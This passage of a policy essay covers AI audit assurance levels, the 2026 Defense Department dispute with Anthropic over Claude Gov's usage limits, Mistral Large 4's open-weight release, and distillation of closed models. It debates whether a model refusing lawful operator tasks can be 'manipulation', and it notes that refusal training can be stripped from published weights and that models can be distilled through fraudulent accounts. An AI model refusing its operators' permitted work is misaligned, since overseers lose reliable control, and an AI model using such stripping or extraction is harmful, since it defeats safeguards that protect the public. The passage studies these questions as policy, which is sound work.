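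The Illinois audit is harder to classify. Its attention to internal controls resembles AAL-2, but an auditor who only reads documents would lack even the API access of AAL-1. For example, a company might promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can read the test report and confirm that the right executive signed it, but would need to see the full set of tests or rerun a sample to find out whether the company reported only the favourable ones. The Act neither guarantees nor forbids this, so the auditor's access largely depends on how hard they push for what is "reasonably necessary". The audit cannot reach AAL-3 while the developer pays for it, because that level requires funding from someone else.

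Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. For things that change slowly, such as governance and security practices, they suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews. Illinois's annual audits mostly cover these slower-changing practices, so the reports could remain useful for judging how a company makes decisions, provided that nobody treats them as certifying its latest model.

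Neither California's laws nor the White House accord sets an assurance level. Under California's laws, a designated organisation could do anything from a three-week API test to a long investigation, though its published methods should help readers tell which it did. Under the accord, a company that hired an auditor on 3 December could at best complete a modest AAL-1 exercise by the end of the month, but the deadline may only require the auditor to be in place by then.

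### Secrecy and cost

Developers fear that auditors will leak their secrets or take them to a competitor, especially if one audit firm serves several developers. Brundage and colleagues take this seriously, and also mention theft, sabotage and legal restrictions on certain data. They reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. For example, in a merger, a "clean team" may study confidential files if its members stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. AI developers could also split the work so that no single auditor sees everything, or keep auditors on site, as OpenAI did in its summer pilot.

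Illinois adopted much of this approach. The technical tools for direct work on models are less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried software from the nonprofit OpenMined that runs evaluations inside secure enclaves. Brundage and colleagues note that those trials covered only small systems not in commercial use.

European access raises an export-control problem that a clean team cannot solve. Many of the Commission's experts will be foreign nationals under US law, and showing them an American model's weights could count as an export. If the US government required a licence, as it did for Anthropic's models in June, a developer without one might have to risk either a European fine for refusing access or US prosecution for granting it. The implementing regulation lets a developer ask for more time but has no specific rule for conflicts with foreign law.

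A $1 million audit equals 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers, and far less for OpenAI or Google. However, the cost estimates could be too low. METR's inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face used about $400,000 of API credits, according to The Next Web. That was an incident investigation rather than an audit, but the credits alone were worth as much as an entire AAL-1 engagement might cost. OpenAI supplied them free, and METR used them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power, but if the company donates it, the auditor has another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

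States also face costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that a July 2025 version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. Lawmakers later amended the bill, so the figure may have changed. Registration fees will help pay for the scheme. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed the bill in August 2025.

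Illinois may have set its penalties too low to remove the financial incentive to skip an audit. A developer that skips one risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the first penalty. A large developer would probably comply anyway to avoid the publicity and the lawsuit.

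## Government contracts: from testing a model to relying on it

An agency that has built a model into its intelligence analysis can't give it up as easily as a government institute that has finished testing it. The agency therefore wants to know that the supplier won't withdraw the model or make it refuse certain work, while the supplier may want to keep some control over how the agency uses it. In 2026 the US Defense Department (the "Department of War" in the court papers) clashed with Anthropic over two uses of Claude. The lawsuits revealed more about who controls a model on government systems than the testing agreements have.

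### From a commercial licence to unlimited rights

Defense Department contracts have long recognised several grades of rights in software. The grade depends mostly on whether the software is a commercial product and who paid to develop it.

| Grade | Usual case | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial licence | Software sold to the public | Whatever the vendor's ordinary licence allows, unless it conflicts with federal law or the parties negotiate other terms |
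| Restricted rights | Other software developed entirely at private expense | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it, with narrow permission to involve contractors |
| Government-purpose rights | Software developed with a mix of public and private money | Use, copy and modify it freely within government, and let outsiders do so for government purposes; after a set period, normally five years, the rights become unlimited |
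| Unlimited rights | Software developed entirely with public money | Use, copy, modify and publish it for any purpose, and let anyone else do the same |

Claude and GPT are privately funded commercial products, so negotiations would naturally start from a commercial licence. The vendor can include limits on use, and the agency can try to negotiate them away. Government-purpose rights would let the agency give the software to a rival company for government work, and frontier developers are unlikely to accept that for their weights. An agency that pays for a specialised version might get wider rights to the work it funded, but those rights would be of little use without the underlying model.

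The grades also assume that the government has received the software. An agency using a hosted model does not receive the program, so it could not exercise even a broad right to copy it.

### Who controls a model on a government system

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would also use it, and the planned work included nuclear security.

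Running a model on Venado requires a copy of its weights there, so the laboratory physically holds a copy, whatever the contract says about ownership. If the machine is cut off from the internet, OpenAI can't update or delete the model by itself. Somebody has to bring in a new file, and the laboratory's staff have to load it and could delete the old one or keep it. The contract presumably covers this, but its terms on expiry, deletion, fine-tuning and inspection do not appear to be public. It is also unclear whether OpenAI encrypted the weights in a way that would let it withhold the key.

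Much more is public about Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, which the Defense Department has used since March 2025 through partner companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the following facts as undisputed:

- Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or a prime contractor.
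- After that, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts.
- A tool inside Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.
- Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model as if it were ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before approving it for use.

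Claude Gov is therefore a hosted model that its developer can't switch off. Anthropic could enforce its limits on use only through a contract, and it couldn't see whether the department complied. The department could keep running the model it had but depended on Anthropic for a better one.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

Until late 2025 the relationship had gone well. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July it had signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for defence customers was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

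That autumn Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include a similar term. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not have satisfied him.

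The practical gap between the sides may have been narrow. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to letting a supplier enforce these limits by contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A military planner would understandably find that unacceptable.

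### The designation and the phase-out

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the department exclude it from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

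Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen on 1 September. Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week.

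The long military phase-out suggests that the department had come to rely on Claude. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the transition, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A gradual changeover makes sense for software that people depend on, but is harder to reconcile with the claim that the supplier was too dangerous to use. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

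### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 (part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, or FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
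| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | The exclusion stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In August she found that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She also found the evidence of risk unconvincing. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had said Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might be corrupted. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while negotiating with the company.

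The other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a company "willing and able" to enforce its contract limits through training might leave a defence system unable to respond in an emergency (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

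This is the department's best argument, because Anthropic can shape the next version of a model in training without access to the deployed one, and testers may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the argument applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended on trust.

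The evidence of past refusals was also fairly weak. One episode involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

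The courts also disagreed about motive. Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to these measures, since Anthropic had worked under similar limits for two years while officials praised its product. I find her reading more convincing because Hegseth publicly attacked the company's "arrogance", at least for the order against all commercial dealings, which went well beyond choosing a supplier.

 

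### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

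In the meantime, the FASCSA exclusion applies. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the restriction covers work done to perform a government contract, and that whether it also covers a contractor's general office work depends on the case. Lin's injunction still prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's blanket order, though each agency can lawfully choose another supplier.

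It is unclear how much the department still uses Claude. Mondaq gives the department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities as 30 September, later than the original 180-day deadline. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department cancelled its contracts after the designation, but the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the department's National Security Agency started using Anthropic's Mythos in April.

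The department's victory lets it refuse to buy Claude and bar contractors from using Claude in defence work, but it does not give the department the right to use Claude for the two purposes Anthropic ruled out.

### Who should decide what a purchased model may do

The government's supporters appeal to democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use is a risk even if it means no harm. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Commanders cannot plan around limits that a supplier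 adds later, as they can around limits known in advance.

Anthropic agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It claimed only that a developer may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe or undemocratic. The developer has tested the model and knows how it tends to fail. The limits were also in the contract from the start, so the department knew about them when it agreed to buy.

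I think the government should decide how to fight, and a company should be able to decide what it sells. These principles conflict only if the government cannot buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. The parties could also have addressed Swingle's worry with a contract that fixed the permitted uses for its whole term and gave the department a tested version that Anthropic could not change.

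Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, objected that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If "manipulate" is read broadly, it is hard to say where the power ends. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would also be a supply-chain risk if it threatened to cut off an agency that hadn't paid its bills.

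The government's argument would be stronger if every capable developer insisted on the same limits, because a few companies would then have a real veto over national policy. Congress could deal with that by passing laws on the two disputed uses, surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would settle the rules for every supplier and administration.

### What compulsory powers could transfer

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lin said that using it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth called the company a danger.

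The act's best-known power lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business. A company that normally supplies the product generally has to accept such an order, but the regulations allow it to refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were among those terms. The government might have relied on the act's broader power to allocate materials and services. It is far from settled whether either power could make a developer drop a usage limit, let alone retrain a model to remove its refusals.

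Neither power would have made the government the owner of Claude. The act once allowed the government to requisition property, but that part lapsed in 1953. Another federal law lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission, though the owner can claim compensation. That law doesn't require anyone to hand over a secret file, and Henderson and Lemley argued that copyright may not cover weights at all. If the government seized the weights under another authority, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation.

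In this case the government hardly needed to seize anything to keep the existing model running, because Claude Gov was already on systems that Anthropic could not reach. The government did need permission for the two uses and a supply of new models. A compulsory order might have provided the permission, but new models would have required Anthropic's researchers to keep working. A seized copy would probably have fallen behind competing models within months.

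### The GSA clause and the June memorandum

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, circulated a draft contract clause that would require its AI vendors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose. The draft reportedly also said that a system must not refuse work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. This second requirement would go further, because it concerns how the model behaves as well as what the contract permits.

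An irrevocable licence can still expire. If the term is one year, the vendor may not cancel the licence early, but the agency's right ends after that year. The clause's effect therefore depends heavily on the licence term, and also on where the model runs. If the vendor hosts the model and switches it off, the agency can claim breach of contract but can no longer use the model. If the agency has the weights, the vendor can't switch the model off, and an irrevocable licence also removes its legal power to stop the agency from using it during the term.

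GSA took comments on the draft in the spring. It is unclear whether the agency has since adopted any version of it. A draft doesn't bind vendors unless they accept it in a contract.

National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed three days after Executive Order 14409, promotes wider use of advanced models in national-security agencies. It also calls for the agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and complies with the law and government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology, which could include joint testing and technical support.

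"Controllable" could mean that a model does what its operator tells it. In light of the dispute with Anthropic, it could also mean that the supplier should have no say over lawful uses. Under either reading, NSPM-11 is an instruction to agencies, so an agency that wants a company's model still has to negotiate a contract for it.

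## Open weights and distillation: access that leaves a lasting copy

Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov once it was on the Defense Department's systems, but it knew who had the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who has them, because anyone can download the file and pass it on. Even if the weights stay private, another company can train its own model on answers it has collected from the developer's model, a process called distillation. The new model keeps what it learned after the access ends.

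### Mistral Large 4 before and after 29 October

The French developer Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in two stages, starting with a public preview on 6 October 2026. According to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, users could reach the model only through an endpoint with protective filters, and the weights were to follow in three weeks, after safety tests. Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, said the company would spend that time working with trusted partners and governments so that the open weights would help defenders and not attackers. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *France's Mistral unveils 'Le Chonk', its latest model in sovereign AI push*, wrongly said on launch day that customers could already download the model.

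*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days after the three-week mark. Mistral had trained the model for three more weeks after the preview, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, had risen from 28% to 41%. A customer who assessed the preview had therefore assessed a weaker model than the one whose weights became permanently available.

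The table compares what Mistral could do at each stage.

| Action | During the preview | After publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off one user | Cancel the user's key | Cancel the key, but the user can run a copy |
| Withdraw the model from everyone | Close the endpoint | Remove the official download, but existing copies still work |
| Filter dangerous requests | On every request | Only on its own service |
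| Replace a faulty version | Swap it on the server | Publish a new file, which users may ignore |
| Watch for misuse | On its own service | Not on private copies |

The Geek's *Мistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами* reports that Mistral promotes open weights by arguing that nobody can centrally shut off access to them. This would appeal to a European bank that lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight in June. But criminals can also download and adapt Le Chonk, and Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says advanced models need monitoring and controls wherever they come from.

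The main safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over three sets of test prompts, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures describe the model as published, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

Mistral has acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, points out that people who run the weights themselves get these improvements only by installing a new version. Attackers have good reason to keep the old version, even if careful companies install the new one.

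A developer that publishes one model can still restrict another. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral gives a specialised variant only to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense, much as Anthropic and OpenAI offer such variants to vetted users.

The cost of hardware limits who can run Large 4, but it is a poor long-term substitute for control over the file. Cornelißen cites a figure of eight Nvidia B300 processors for the standard version, and Stanciuc says that a compressed version runs on four. Few people have that hardware on their desks, but an ordinary data centre could run the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that its model, with 816 billion weights, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

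### What the licences restrict, and what they can end

Mistral adapted the Large 4 licence from the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in open-source software. Cornelißen reports that most users may use, modify, further train and pass on the model, commercially or not, as long as they include the licence notice. However, a company needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use if it runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving outsiders access to a model through an API or hosted endpoint with real control over the inputs. A firm that builds Large 4 into one fixed feature of its software doesn't need a separate licence, but the licence doesn't specify how freely customers may write their own prompts before that feature counts as a hosting business.

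Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, has a similar rule. According to Willison (2026), the licence for the earlier K2 required only that very large commercial products display the model's name, while K3's requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. The threshold is $20 million in annual revenue, which Interconnected calls "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Like Mistral, Moonshot first offered its model only on its own platform. K3 became available there on 16 July, and Moonshot published the weights later that month.

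Both rules protect the developer's income from hosting. They are fairly easy to enforce, because a company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it. Neither gives the developer a practical way to control somebody who runs the model in private.

Termination clauses vary more. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 lets the company end the agreement if the user breaches any term, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the model. The Mistral Research License, which does not govern Large 4, ends automatically if the user sues, claiming that the model infringes the user's own intellectual property. Cornelißen's account of the Large 4 licence mentions no termination clause, and the standard MIT licence has none. The MIT licence isn't expressly irrevocable either, so lawyers could argue about whether Mistral may withdraw its permission.

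That argument would change very little for someone who already has the file, because the copy runs with or without a valid licence. If Meta terminates a company's Llama licence, the company can still run the model exactly as before. To stop it, Meta has to find out that the company is still using the model, prove it and go to court, and a court order would still rely on the company to delete every copy. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* makes the same distinction about an earlier Mistral model, whose API users are subject to platform controls while people who run the weights are bound only by a contract.

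Even when no licence has been terminated, people may be able to run a model they have no permission to use. According to ScanCode LicenseDB, the Llama 4 licence grants no rights in the multimodal models (those that also handle images) to people domiciled in the EU or to companies based there, though they may use other firms' products that include the models. A company based in Lyon that obtains the weights has no licence, but it can run the model as well as a licensed company elsewhere.

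Public authorities face the same limit. The European Commission might order a developer to take a dangerous open model off the EU market. That would end official downloads and lawful hosting there, but it would not delete the copies already on private machines, many of them outside Europe.

### Testing a model without asking

Evaluators avoid much of the trouble described in earlier sections when a model's weights are published. CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 in July without needing an invitation, and a university or a rival company could have done the same. A tester with the weights of Large 4 has white-box access on its own machines and can repeat a disputed test years later on the same file. The developer cannot cut the test short or edit the findings.

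Open weights probably help most with testing safeguards. An outside evaluator of a closed model usually has to ask the developer for a version with the refusals removed. With open weights, the evaluator can try to remove them itself and measure how much work an attacker would need to do the same. Stock similarly argues that outsiders can check an open model more easily. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing both open and closed models, according to Mistral.

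However, weights don't include the training data or the developer's internal incident reports, and a small institute may not be able to afford eight top-end processors. If testers first see a model when everyone else does, they can warn the public about a dangerous ability but cannot get the developer to fix it before release. The US preview would not solve this, since it reportedly excludes open models. Mistral's three weeks with filters and selected partners left some room for such fixes, but the company kept training the model throughout.

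### How distillation works

Distillation began as an ordinary engineering technique. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed how to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Companies use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about using someone else's model as the teacher without permission.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The student starts with different probabilities from the teacher's, and training adjusts its weights to bring the two closer. A standard measure of the distance between them, for a prompt x, is

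L = Σ P(y | x) · ln [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ]

where P is the teacher's probability for an answer y, Q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. L is zero when the two agree exactly. The student's developer averages L over many prompts and changes the student's weights to make the average smaller.

Suppose both models see a line of code and must say whether it is safe. For simplicity, there are only three possible answers.

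| Answer | Teacher | Student at first | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| "Unsure" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Distance L | – | 0.184 | 0.023 |

The distance starts at 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.184, and training removes most of it. The student now assigns more probability to "no", as the teacher does, although its training included no explanation of why the line is unsafe.

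API customers often see only the answer, not the probabilities. Distillation still works, because a developer can train the student on sampled answers. If someone asks the teacher this question ten times, the answer will be "no" about seven times, "yes" twice and "unsure" once. The developer then trains the student to make those ten answers as likely as possible. With enough samples, this moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, but less efficiently than training on the probabilities directly. In practice, a distiller would ask many different questions and would prefer answers with the reasoning written out, because each carries much more information than a single word.

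The student does not acquire the teacher's weights. It has its own, and may have a different design and a fraction of the size. It learns to imitate the answers the teacher gave to questions from the student's developer, and may do badly on other kinds of questions. Someone who steals the weights, by contrast, gets all of the teacher's abilities at once, including those that the filters would have blocked.

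A company that distils a model has not copied the file, so the owner can't point to identical weights as evidence and has to base any legal claim mainly on the terms of service. But the distilled model is as permanent as a stolen file. Cancelling the company's account does not remove what the distilled model has learned, and the original model's filters do not come with it.

### The accusations of 2026

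In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out Gemini's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

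The three accused companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment on Anthropic's claims. In 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek had denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but said that web pages in its training data contained some text written by OpenAI's models. That is a plausible explanation for incidental copying, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation about accounts that queried Claude directly.

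Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other technical records, with support from industry partners in some cases. It did not publish those records, so outsiders cannot repeat the count or confirm who was behind the accounts. Anthropic competes with all three companies and has argued for tighter export controls on China. That is a reason to want an independent check, but it is not evidence that the numbers are wrong.

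Even if the counts are right, they do not show how much each company gained. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions used to train a large model. MiniMax's would come to about 26 billion, which is a lot for the later stages of training, where developers teach a model to write code or use tools. DeepSeek, the best-known company on the list, accounts for less than 1% of the total by these counts.

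An independent examiner would need Anthropic's logs and the accused company's training data to settle the question. Weaker evidence is easy to misread. For example, a model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from Claude's answers on the open web.

### What a developer can prevent

A developer's first protection is a contractual ban on copying. Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* forbid "model extraction or stealing" for its hosted products, even though Mistral gives away some of its weights. A ban gives the developer clear grounds to close an account, and perhaps to sue. It will deter a company with a reputation and assets in the same country. It is much less effective against a foreign company that a court cannot easily reach, and it does not bind a third party who finds the model's collected answers online.

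Rate limits cap how much each account can use a model in a given time, which makes distillation slower and more expensive. But they can't easily separate a distiller from a busy customer. Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer could reach in a few weeks of normal work. A limit low enough to stop collection on that scale would drive away many paying customers.

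Monitoring is more promising because it lets the developer look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Monitoring can stop a campaign from collecting more answers, but it cannot recover those already collected. It also requires the developer to keep and examine customers' prompts, at least for a while, and some customers pay for a service that does not store them.

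Developers can also reveal less in each answer, for example by showing only a summary of the model's reasoning and withholding word probabilities. This gives the student model less to learn from. But evaluators need those details to test a model properly, so a developer that hides them from the public has to provide them to its testers separately.

None of these measures applies to a model with open weights. A distiller can run Large 4 on its own machines, read every output probability and run as many queries as its hardware allows.

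### How long a restriction on a closed model matters

Keeping a closed model from the public achieves less once anyone can download an equally capable one. Estimates of how soon that happens differ. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. In spring 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. In June, Anthropic forecast that many companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but that forecast covers closed rivals as well as open ones.

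By late October the gap in test scores between open and closed models looked wide. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Cornelißen gives 59 points for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, had 32, and Large 4 had 26. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Large 4 narrowly led the open models with 19.7%, but Opus 5.5 scored 46%. Converting the index gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 32 on the same version of the index. The gap can also change quickly. Moonshot had promised another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November, with a reported 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 41% for Large 4.

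The next table applies three possible lags to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The last column assumes that patches for flaws found with Anthropic's models continue at the April-to-October average of about 9,300 every six months.

| If open models trail by | An open equivalent would arrive around | A 30-day preview uses up | Patches by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | July 2026 | 33% of the lag | 4,700 |
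| 8 months | December 2026 | 12% | 12,400 |
| 12 months | April 2027 | 8% | 18,600 |

These dates are rough because the average lag on general tests is a poor guide to the lag in any one ability. An open model could trail badly in most subjects and still be good at finding software flaws. Mistral and the Chinese developers are training their models heavily on cybersecurity, so the lag there may well be shorter than average.

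On every row of the table, restricting a closed model delays foreign attackers' access to a model of similar strength by months, not years. The 18-day export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could hardly have changed when they would get one, unless it also slowed the developers trying to catch up. An eight-month delay would still be useful if defenders used the time. At their pace so far, though, they would have released about 12,400 patches for some 135,000 reported flaws by the end of it, so most of the patching would probably remain to be done.

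The lag also depends partly on the restrictions. Developers can't distill a model they can't query, so limiting Mythos to vetted organisations may keep its rivals further behind than a public launch would have. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. If much of the progress of open models comes from distillation, restricting access to the strongest closed models keeps open ones behind for longer than the table suggests. The table's dates need no adjustment if open-model developers would have made the same progress through their own research.

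The case for restricting the closed model becomes much weaker once an equivalent open-weight model exists. Attackers could then use the open model without a provider logging their activity or suspending their accounts, while a small hospital's security team might still be waiting for Anthropic to approve its application to use the closed one.
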